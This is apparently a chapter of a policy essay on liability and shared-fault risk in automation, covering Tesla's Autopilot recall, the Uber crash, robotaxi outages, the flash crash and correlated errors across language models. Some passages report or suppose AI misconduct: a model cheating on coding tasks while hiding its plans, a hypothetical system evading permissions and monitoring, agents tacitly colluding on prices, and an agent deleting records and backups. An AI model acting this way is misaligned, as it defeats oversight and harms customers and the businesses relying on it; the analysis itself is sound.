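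The alert, the glance and the hedge all caused the crash, in the sense that it would not have happened if any one of them had been missing. But someone is to blame only if they should have acted differently, and the owner of the hedge may have been in hospital all summer, unable to trim it. Liability, the legal duty to pay, does not always require blame. In most countries the employer would be liable for the driver's carelessness even if it had done nothing wrong. The employer is probably also best placed to prevent the next crash, since it could silence the app in every moving van with one update. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, calls the party that can most readily prevent a harm the "cheapest cost avoider".

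### From blaming drivers to changing cars and roads

Before 1966, the American car industry's formula for road safety was engineering, education and enforcement. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues point out that "engineering" meant road engineering. Education and enforcement were for drivers, so no part of the formula concerned the car. The paper's title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), replacing speed with AUC, a common score for how well a model classifies things.

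Nader distinguished the crash from a "second collision", in which the people inside hit the steering wheel, dashboard or windscreen. The carmaker had decided what they would hit, so a driver could be to blame for the crash while the manufacturer was best placed to prevent the death. A seat belt, for example, protects its wearer whoever caused the crash. NHTSA tested Nader's most famous example, the Chevrolet Corvair, and concluded in 1972 that it was no more likely to roll over than similar cars of its time, but his argument about the second collision did not depend on the Corvair.

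The Safe System approach extends this reasoning to roads. Sweden adopted it in 1997 in a policy called Vision Zero, whose long-term goal is that nobody dies or suffers serious injury in traffic. Road users must still follow the rules, but if they predictably fail to, the designers of roads and vehicles have to take further steps.

| Country | Road deaths in 1997 | Road deaths in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
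| Sweden | 541 | 229 | −58% |
| Great Britain | 3,599 | 1,624 | −55% |
| United States | 42,013 | 40,901 | −3% |

Sweden's fall in road deaths is impressive, especially as its population grew by almost a fifth. But Britain did nearly as well using many of the same measures, such as speed cameras and roundabouts, without adopting Vision Zero as Sweden did in 1997. So we can't tell from national totals how much the philosophy itself achieved. The evidence for particular measures is stronger. Sweden put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, and evaluations found that deaths on those roads fell by about three quarters, presumably without drivers becoming more careful.

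Advocates of automated vehicles often repeat the older view when they claim that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. The figure comes from an NHTSA study of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, in which investigators gave each crash a single "critical reason". Missy Cummings, writing in IEEE Spectrum, quotes the agency's explanation that the driver's error was only the last event in the causal chain and that nobody should read it as the cause of the crash. With one reason per crash, the study could not record both that a driver misjudged a bend and that the bend was badly lit. The figure therefore doesn't show how many crashes replacing human drivers would prevent. Waymo's low injury rate is much better evidence that replacing the driver can help. Cummings adds that automation moves human error from the end of the chain to the beginning, where programmers make it.

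### Tesla's Autopilot recall

On 12 December 2023, after eight weeks of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Drivers had misused the cars, but the defect Tesla reported in its filing was in the design, because the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the agency's review of 956 crashes. The agency set aside about half, for reasons such as inadequate data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to. In 145 the car slid off a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had switched off the automatic steering without realising it. Foreseeable misuse appears to have played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

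Many of the drivers were inattentive. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of 109 frontal crashes with adequate data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, in which a car at 60 mph covers 440 feet. Yet these drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, so the checks evidently did not measure attention. Autopilot also resisted drivers' steering corrections and switched its steering off if they persisted, whereas competing systems allowed small corrections. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged overconfidence, while competitors used words like "assist".

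NHTSA could not show that Autopilot crashed more often per mile than its competitors, because Tesla's cars did not report every crash and other companies collected their data differently. It relied on the pattern of avoidable crashes instead. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla filed the recall but disagreed with the agency's findings.

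NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8 percent of the recalled cars had received the remedy, a software update, by the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened a recall query in April 2024, lists 20 later crashes of the same kinds. It also notes that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. Relying on drivers' choices seems an odd way to correct a design that left too much to them. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the agency covered the driver-facing camera, it found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update.

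Crashes have continued. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes cases found in federal filings in November. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the more capable of the two systems, but a person must still supervise it. The filings report only that one of the systems was on, and redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge what part it played. NHTSA has also stepped up an investigation of whether FSD warns drivers when glare or fog blinds its cameras. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek.

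Courts have had to divide the blame. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee had pressed the accelerator to exceed a 45 mph limit and was using Autopilot on an unsuitable road. He admitted he was wrong and settled separately, but the jury still held Tesla significantly responsible (Fortune, 2025). It put Tesla's share at 33 percent and awarded about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

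A judge upheld the verdict in February, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, arguing that such awards discourage useful innovation (ifeng, 2026, relaying a report by Electrek). Tesla maintains that its technology had nothing to do with the crash. In September it settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026).

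Sometimes the driver is even more to blame. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame Tesla. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in Texas in which the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down and the car hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. But even if drivers deserved most of the blame in every case, Tesla would usually be best placed to prevent the next crash, because it can change two million cars with one update and nobody can make all their drivers attentive.

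### When every part works

Drivers and Autopilot both had faults, but Kroll and colleagues are more interested in accidents in which every part meets its specification, the written description of what it should do. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, collision-avoidance devices correctly told the crew of an airliner to climb and the crew of a cargo plane to descend. An air traffic controller, who could not see those instructions, had just told the airliner to descend. The airliner's crew obeyed the controller and the cargo plane's crew obeyed their device, so both planes descended and collided, killing 71 people. The controller was overworked and had noticed the danger late, but both devices worked and each crew followed an instruction it had reason to trust. The rules had not made it clear enough which instruction took priority.

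Kroll and colleagues describe an AI model built for American health care to identify patients who needed extra help. Its developers used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. It could have passed any test of how well it predicted costs, because the fault was in choosing costs as the target.

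Kroll and colleagues conclude that testing a model alone cannot show that a system is safe, because the system also includes the people who use the model, the tools it controls and the incentives of the company that deploys it. Boeing told regulators that a control subsystem for the 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. The version in the 737 MAX differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues still consider component tests necessary.

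Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. They argue that harm arises when people, organisations and technology interact, and that talk of hypothetical future machines distracts from harm that AI already does. People who fear a model's own aims reply that the hazard can lie partly in the model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) gives the classic example of a system programmed to minimise human suffering. Since people always find some way to suffer, its best solution is to kill everyone. Such a system may identify exactly what its designers meant but have no goal of carrying it out, and if it is capable enough, it may try to get round permissions and monitoring.

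The reply is right that a model's aims can be a hazard. An OpenAI model kept cheating on programming tasks after it stopped writing down its plans, though that is far less serious than killing everyone. The systems approach could also account for such a model. Kroll and colleagues recommend a method called STAMP, in which analysts map which parts of a system control which others, and what feedback the controllers receive. A model that conceals misconduct corrupts that feedback, so an analyst who ruled out risk from the model in advance would miss the problem. But even a model with good aims can misread an instruction, and it will do far more damage if somebody has given it permission to delete everything.

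### The nearest human

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide and decided that Uber had no criminal liability. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

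The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, despite having had limited control. Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to Vasquez, and point out that people who only supervise automation tend to become complacent and lose track of what is happening.

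Vasquez was still partly to blame, since video from the car showed the driver repeatedly looking down. But Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and had switched off the car's original emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The company could have reversed either decision across its whole fleet, but punishing one driver did not force it to.

Testing components separately can make blame more likely to fall on the human operator. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that the main causes lay in how the pilots and the automation interacted, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the crew appeared to be at fault.

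A bookkeeper who approves an AI agent's payments could end up in the same position. With 400 payments to approve in an eight-hour day, the bookkeeper has 72 seconds for each, and will probably spend less after months in which nearly all are correct. When a fraudulent invoice gets through, the log will record that a human approved it. Before blaming the bookkeeper, an investigator should ask whether anyone could have spotted the fraud in that time with the information on the screen.

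### The deleted records, party by party

Scherer describes AI development as diffuse, because people far apart can work on the same project, and discrete, because they may design its components without coordinating. On one day in April 2015, nine people made 19 changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning software. According to their profiles, they were in at least four countries, and they could not know which products would later include their work. Scherer also thought AI needed little visible infrastructure. That is no longer true of the most capable models, which developers train in enormous data centres, but it is often true of the products other companies build on them.

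The company whose agent deleted all its customer records, including the backups, depended on such a chain.

| Party | What it contributed | When it would be to blame | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | A tendency to interpret ambiguous clean-up tasks drastically | If it knew and did not warn anyone | Retrain the model and notify deployers |
| Deployer of the agent | Unlimited permission to delete | If the agent could have done its job with less | Require approval for large deletions |
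| Tool supplier, which made the database | One command that erased records and backups | If it ignored a standard precaution | Keep deleted data for 30 days |
| User and employer | A vague instruction and no separate copy | If they ignored clear advice | Keep a copy that the agent cannot reach |

All four contributed, but perhaps none deserves much blame. The database supplier may have written its command for human administrators, who would have known what they were doing. Still, the supplier may be best placed to prevent a repeat, because a 30-day recovery period would protect its customers from every agent and careless employee. Retraining the model would help only that model's customers, but it might also prevent drastic actions unrelated to databases.

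Examining the parts separately can be misleading. Suppose the model deletes too much in one of every 200 ambiguous tasks, a human approver misses one bad deletion in ten, and the backups fail one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the company will permanently lose its records in one task out of 200,000. But the approver may see only a request to "remove duplicate entries", which sounds right. If the approver therefore catches no bad deletions, the risk rises to one in 20,000. If the agent can also delete the backups, it rises to one in 200. The company could therefore underestimate its risk by a factor of a thousand even if each supplier quoted an accurate failure rate for its own part.

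### Paying without finding a culprit

Under ordinary negligence law, the victim has to show that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was a foreseeable result. Scherer worries that if a system keeps learning after its release, courts may find its behaviour too unforeseeable to hold its designers liable. Victims could then go uncompensated even when the system clearly harmed them.

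Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with part of this problem by requiring that, before a vehicle may legally drive itself, a company accept responsibility for how it drives. This company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is called the authorised self-driving entity. It must show that it has the money and competence for the role, and regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation. A licensed operator takes on further duties for vehicles that travel without anyone in charge. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over if the car gives enough warning. A 2018 British law makes the insurer compensate victims of a self-driving car and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

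The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and announced in 2025 that it would allow small driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. The Act would not have moved responsibility away from Tesla's drivers, because Autopilot requires constant supervision and so does not count as self-driving. But it does make it an offence to market a system in a way likely to confuse people about whether the car can drive itself. The duty to take over could recreate the moral crumple zone if the warning is too short.

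A government could require a named company to be responsible for every deployment of an AI agent with dangerous permissions. The deployer is the obvious choice, since it selects the model and sets the permissions. The company whose records were deleted would then know whom to approach, even if the fault turned out to be in the model.

Strict liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took all reasonable care. Sharkey describes how American courts first let people injured by a car sue a manufacturer they had never dealt with, and later developed strict liability in response to mass production. Sharkey wants courts to treat AI as a product too, and argues that the developer of a model may be liable for a defective component even if another company built the final service.

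Strict liability in its purest form covers manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, as when a bottle has a hairline crack. When the design itself is dangerous, most American courts weigh its risks against its benefits, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care. Copies of an AI model all have the same weights, so they almost never depart from the design, and a victim would usually have to challenge the design itself.

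Compensation also depends on the type of loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, compensates only individuals. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, so the company would get nothing under the directive for its customer records. The company would have to rely on its contracts, which software suppliers usually write to limit what they owe.

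Scherer proposes using strict liability to encourage companies to have their AI systems certified. An agency would certify systems it considered safe. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, while companies behind uncertified systems would be strictly liable. The scheme is milder than a licence because companies could still sell uncertified systems, but it would do little to restrain a company that could not afford to pay for the harm it risked.

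No-fault compensation pays victims without deciding whether anyone did anything wrong. New Zealand has compensated people injured in accidents this way since 1974, and in return they give up the right to sue for compensation. An AI fund could be especially useful when the person at fault can't be found, as with an anonymous user of an open-weight model. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau does something similar for victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, using money from the insurance industry. But a careless company would pay no more than a careful one unless the fund charged more to companies with bad records. To do that, the fund would need data on incidents and exposure that AI regulators mostly lack.

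### When everyone is responsible

People who study shared responsibility have long worried that it can leave no one being held responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. After the records disappear, the developer can point to the permissions, the deployer to the model, the database supplier to the agent, and all three to the employee's vague instruction, and all of these claims may be true.

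Splitting liability can also remove the incentive to prevent losses. Suppose the database supplier could prevent $100,000 of expected losses by spending $30,000 on a recovery period for deleted data. If it had to pay for the whole loss, it would make the change. If a court divided every loss equally among the four parties, the supplier would save only $25,000 and would be better off doing nothing, even though the change would save $70,000 overall.

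Vision Zero avoids some of this by dividing responsibility unequally. If drivers keep making the same mistake, the road's designers have to act. But this is mostly a political commitment, and a Swedish driver who breaks the law still faces punishment far more often than an engineer who designed a dangerous junction. Kroll and colleagues observe that organisations with strong safety records spread safety work widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision.

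A law on AI agents could do the same by making a named deployer compensate the victim in full and letting it recover the money from any supplier whose part was at fault. The database supplier would bear the whole $100,000 if the missing recovery period caused the loss. Small deployers would need insurance, as drivers do, because a bankrupt company could not compensate the victim. They would also need enough information to claim against suppliers. A deployer could itself become a moral crumple zone if it cannot see the model's logs and its supplier does not tell it about known faults.

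## Failures of identical copies and of interacting systems

Insurance lets a small deployer promise to pay for harm it could not afford alone, but it works only if customers have their accidents at different times. Human drivers mostly do. Ice and public holidays affect many of them at once, but one driver's glance at a phone doesn't affect whether another runs a red light across town. Copies of an AI model have the same weights and therefore the same faults. When many units fail together because they share a fault, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Licensing or suspending individuals does little to prevent such failures. It also does little to prevent harm that arises from interactions between drivers, or between AI agents, who are all following the rules.

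### The same average, very different days

Suppose each of 10,000 units, which could be cars or AI agents, has a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day. An average of 10 will fail per day, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation (the spread around the average) is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3. Most days will then have between 4 and 16 failures, and a day with more than 25 should occur about once in 150 years. If all the units fail together, then on average there are no failures on 999 days out of 1,000 and 10,000 failures on the remaining day, which gives a standard deviation of 10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 316.

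Most real cases lie in between. For *n* units with failure probability *p*, and a correlation of *ρ* between the failures of any two, the variance of the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. With 10,000 units, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 32, although nobody would notice so weak a correlation by watching two units.

If each failure costs $10,000, an insurer will pay an average of $100,000 a day in either case. With independent failures, $250,000 in reserve would cover all but the rarest days. If all the units fail together, the insurer needs $100 million, which would take 1,000 days of premiums to collect, and the failure may come in the first week. Insurers normally become safer as they add customers, because total premiums grow faster than the uncertainty in total claims, but this advantage disappears if all the customers use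 the same model. An insurer could limit how many of its customers depend on one version, or refuse to cover failures that affect a whole version. Refusing would leave deployers unprotected when they most need help.

A regulator who looks for outliers, as a state looks for drivers with many penalty points, would find none, because every unit has a clean record until the day they all fail. The 3/*n* rule is also easy to misuse here, because ten thousand units that can only fail together count as only one trial a day. After a year without a failure, the regulator could conclude only that the daily risk is below about 0.8 percent, which is eight times the true figure.

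Copies that share a fault can fail at different times. Waymo's cars shared a fault that made them pass stopped school buses, but they encountered the buses separately, so the violations happened one at a time and a school district could count them. Copies fail together when something triggers the fault in all of them at once, such as a lost connection, a bad update or an attacker's message. A regulator could therefore learn more by asking a developer what all its copies depend on than by comparing the copies' records.

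### A small rate and a large count

A model that errs once in a million tasks and does a billion tasks a day makes 1,000 errors a day. People who erred once in a thousand tasks would make a million errors doing the same work, so replacing them with the model would prevent most of the harm. A newspaper could still report several of the model's errors every day. The error rate is the right figure for deciding whether to use the model, but a regulator also needs the daily count to estimate how many victims need help and how many complaints to expect.

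It also matters whether the errors are alike. A thousand unrelated errors in hotel bookings inconvenience a thousand people. If a model misapplies one tax rule 1,000 times a day, the error may go unnoticed for three months, and by then 90,000 tax returns will be wrong.

### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

A company might use one developer's model to check the output of another's. This helps most if the two models make different mistakes, and researchers have recently measured how often they do.

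*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) used up to 67 models from 21 providers to look for questions that every model got wrong.

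| Test | Shared errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 71 models | When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time | 33% if they chose wrong options at random |
| Kim and colleagues, 349 models | Same measure, 42% | 13% if they chose at random |
| Kohli, 9 models | All nine wrong on 51 of 1,000 items | Fewer than 1 if errors were independent |
| Chen, 67 models, mathematics | All wrong on 17 of 330 problems | About 7 predicted from how pairs of models err |
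| Chen, science questions without answer options | All wrong on 10 of 79 | None when the same questions were multiple choice |

Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, their votes contain about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. Adding more similar judges can't raise the total above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

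Some of these figures probably exaggerate the problem. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison that allows for each model's tendency to choose certain wrong options. It found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's models still shared some confident errors, but the sample was small and the result was not statistically significant. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model. In Chen's mathematics test, the best model scored only 84 percent, which is low for a benchmark that strong models had nearly mastered. The automatic marking may have rejected some correct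 answers, and an error in the answer key would make every model look wrong on the same question.

Kohli's test included many sentences on which people disagree, but even where at least 80 percent of people gave the same answer, the nine models provided only about 2.7 independent votes. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement between two accurate models is therefore some evidence that they are right, but weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

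### Wuhan and San Francisco

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to Reuters (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that some stood in fast lanes or on elevated roads, and that police recorded no injuries. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), mentions several rear-end collisions. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were.

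Stopping may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but a hundred cars that stop on main roads block traffic and overwhelm the people who are supposed to rescue them. One passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, and other passengers waited up to two hours. Cars returned to some outer districts in August, but 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the company had still not published the specific cause or what it had changed.

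The Chinese government suspended new permits for automated vehicles nationwide a few weeks after the stoppage (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Even companies whose cars had not failed could no longer add to their fleets or expand to new cities. Officials had reason to check whether other fleets depended on a connection in the same way, although no government would stop licensing human drivers because one of them had blocked a road. China was issuing permits again by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). A draft national standard completed in June would address the cause more directly by requiring cars to handle a lost connection safely by themselves.

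A similar failure occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

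Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seven assistants can just about keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 80 assistants, and with fewer the queue will grow until the power returns. Waymo's rule is sensible for a single car and had worked in smaller power cuts.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if a company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a system. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the engineer Philip Koopman, who wants regulators to demand proof that companies can also handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also cut the cars' connection to the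 assistants.

### Jams that nobody causes

Traffic can also jam when no car has a fault. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment in which 22 people drove on a single-lane circle 230 metres around. The researchers asked them to drive at a steady 30 km/h. The circle had no junctions or narrow places, and traffic flowed freely at first. Then small differences in spacing grew until several cars had to stop briefly. The jam moved backwards around the circle as cars left the front of it and others joined the back.

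The jam forms because drivers react slightly late to the car ahead and so brake slightly harder than it did. If each driver slows by 10 percent more than the one in front, a 1 km/h drop in speed grows to about 8 km/h after 22 cars. Drivers with plenty of room can absorb the drop, but on the circle each car had only about 10 metres, including its own length. All 22 people drove in much the same way, so an investigator could not single out one who caused the jam.

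In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a slightly longer circle. Once a jam had formed, they had one car drive at the average speed of the traffic instead of closing every gap. The waves died away, fuel use fell by up to 40 percent, and up to 15 percent more cars got past. In one run a trained human driver did this instead of software. The other drivers had been told to catch up whenever a gap opened, which probably encouraged the waves, and on a real motorway people might move into the space that the controlled car left. Still, the experiment shows that changing how one driver in twenty behaves can clear a jam, even when no single driver caused it.

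Something comparable happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss, closing down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Regulators concluded that an investment company triggered the crash with an order to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, as protection against falling prices. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the company's program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

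High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This added volume allowed the company's program to sell faster even though there were few real buyers.

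Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that not everyone in the business accepted this explanation. The exchange's owner objected that the order was only 1.3 percent of that day's trading in the contract, and less than 9 percent of trading while the program was selling. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and prosecutors said that he had contributed to the crash. But removing Sarao would not have changed how the other programs responded to one another. Bart Chilton, a member of the commission that regulates futures, concluded in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that "there was no one culprit".

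### Groups of AI agents

Researchers have produced similar effects with AI agents in simulations. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues gave groups of five agents a shared lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to the limit. The agents could talk between catches. If each takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers every time. If each takes 15, only 50 tons are left the next month, and the same catch then empties the lake. Across the 15 models tested, most groups ruined their lake, and even the best model's groups kept theirs going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The most capable models did best, so newer ones may manage better. But the agents that emptied the lake broke no rule, because none limited the catch.

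In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economist Sara Fish and colleagues had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents could see earlier prices but could not communicate, yet they settled on prices above the level that competition should produce. Prices were lower, though still above that level, when the researchers told the agents that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. Laws against price fixing generally require an agreement, so customers could be overcharged without either seller breaking the law.

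*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. If real agents behaved this way, businesses would have good reason to compete on speed, as high-frequency traders do. All three experiments show how such harm can arise, but they used simplified settings and models that are now old, so they can't be used to estimate how often it will.

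### Tools that act on the flow

A red light stops careful and careless drivers alike, because its purpose is to keep two streams of traffic apart. Spacing rules similarly apply to all drivers. If Sugiyama's drivers had followed the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front, only about 11 cars, half the actual number, would have fitted on the circle at 30 km/h, which would probably have prevented the jam. Some motorways have signals on their entrance ramps that let cars join a few at a time. Others use overhead signs to lower the speed limit before drivers reach a jam, so that fewer cars pile up behind it. Stern and colleagues point out that such equipment is expensive, which limits how finely it can control traffic.

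The closest counterpart for AI agents is a rate limit. A database might let an agent delete only 50 records an hour, so that somebody has time to notice a mistake before all the records are gone. But a fixed limit also delays legitimate work, and a company can get around it by running more agents. A limit on each agent also doesn't control the total, just as cars can jam even when every driver keeps to the speed limit. A service could instead admit fewer requests when it is busy, as entrance ramps do with cars. It would need to choose its measure of demand carefully, because the program in the flash crash also had a rate limit, which loosened as other programs traded more.

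Agent identification would work like a number plate. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses identifiers that would show other parties they are dealing with an AI agent and could include information such as who is responsible for it. If the identifier also named the model version, a payment service could see that most of its traffic came from one version and prepare for a shared failure. Identifiers would also make it harder for companies to evade rate limits by running more agents. The main objections are that identifiers make it easier to track what people do and that dishonest users can forge them. Services could refuse agents without a verified identifier, but this would shut out some harmless ones. Identification also does not prevent failures by itself, since the robotaxis in Wuhan all had number plates.

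The evidence for using several suppliers is mixed. Suppose two models check the same claims. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Two models that each accept 20 percent of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, will both accept 9.8 percent. Replacing one with a less similar model that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2 percent. But if the replacement accepts 25 percent of false claims, the figure is 9.5 percent.

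Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same in 15 open-weight models. They judged whether each model accepted a claim by applying a simple classifier to its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two different companies.

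The benefit of adding suppliers is also limited. If every model fails on a fraction *π* of tasks, and each of *m* models fails independently with probability *a* on the rest, the chance that all of them fail is *π* + (1 − *π*)*a*^*m*. Adding models reduces only the second term. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error.

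Diversity helps more against failures unrelated to what the models know. A customer with a second supplier could have kept working when Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June 2026, if it had already tested the replacement. A bad update from one developer would also not affect the other's model. But two suppliers may rent the same data centre, so the customer has to check what they have in common. Installing updates in stages gives a little of the same protection.

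A circuit breaker automatically stops activity when some measurement passes a limit. During the flash crash, one paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. A payment service could block transfers by one model version if its rate of forbidden attempts suddenly rose tenfold. But a false alarm would interrupt thousands of businesses at once. People who expect a halt may also rush to act before it. China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, because many people thought it had made investors sell faster.

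Stopping also has to be safe. A short trading halt leaves investors holding what they already had, but a robotaxi that halts in a fast lane becomes an obstacle. An AI agent that stops after taking money from one account, but before adding it to another, leaves the transfer incomplete. A circuit breaker for agents should therefore block new tasks and let the agents finish or reverse the ones they have started. Deployers would need to test this with thousands of copies stopping at once, since a recovery system that can handle one unfinished payment may not cope with ten thousand.

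## Correcting after harm or requiring proof first

A government can require a company to show that its emergency stop works before thousands of AI agents depend on it, or wait until a stop fails and then demand a correction. People on both sides cite cars as evidence. Those who would wait argue that early rules usually guard against the wrong danger, that people die when a useful technology is delayed, and that companies can correct faults once they appear. Those who want proof first reply that some failures would be too large or too fast to correct, and that the people endangered never agreed to the risk.

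### The man with the red flag

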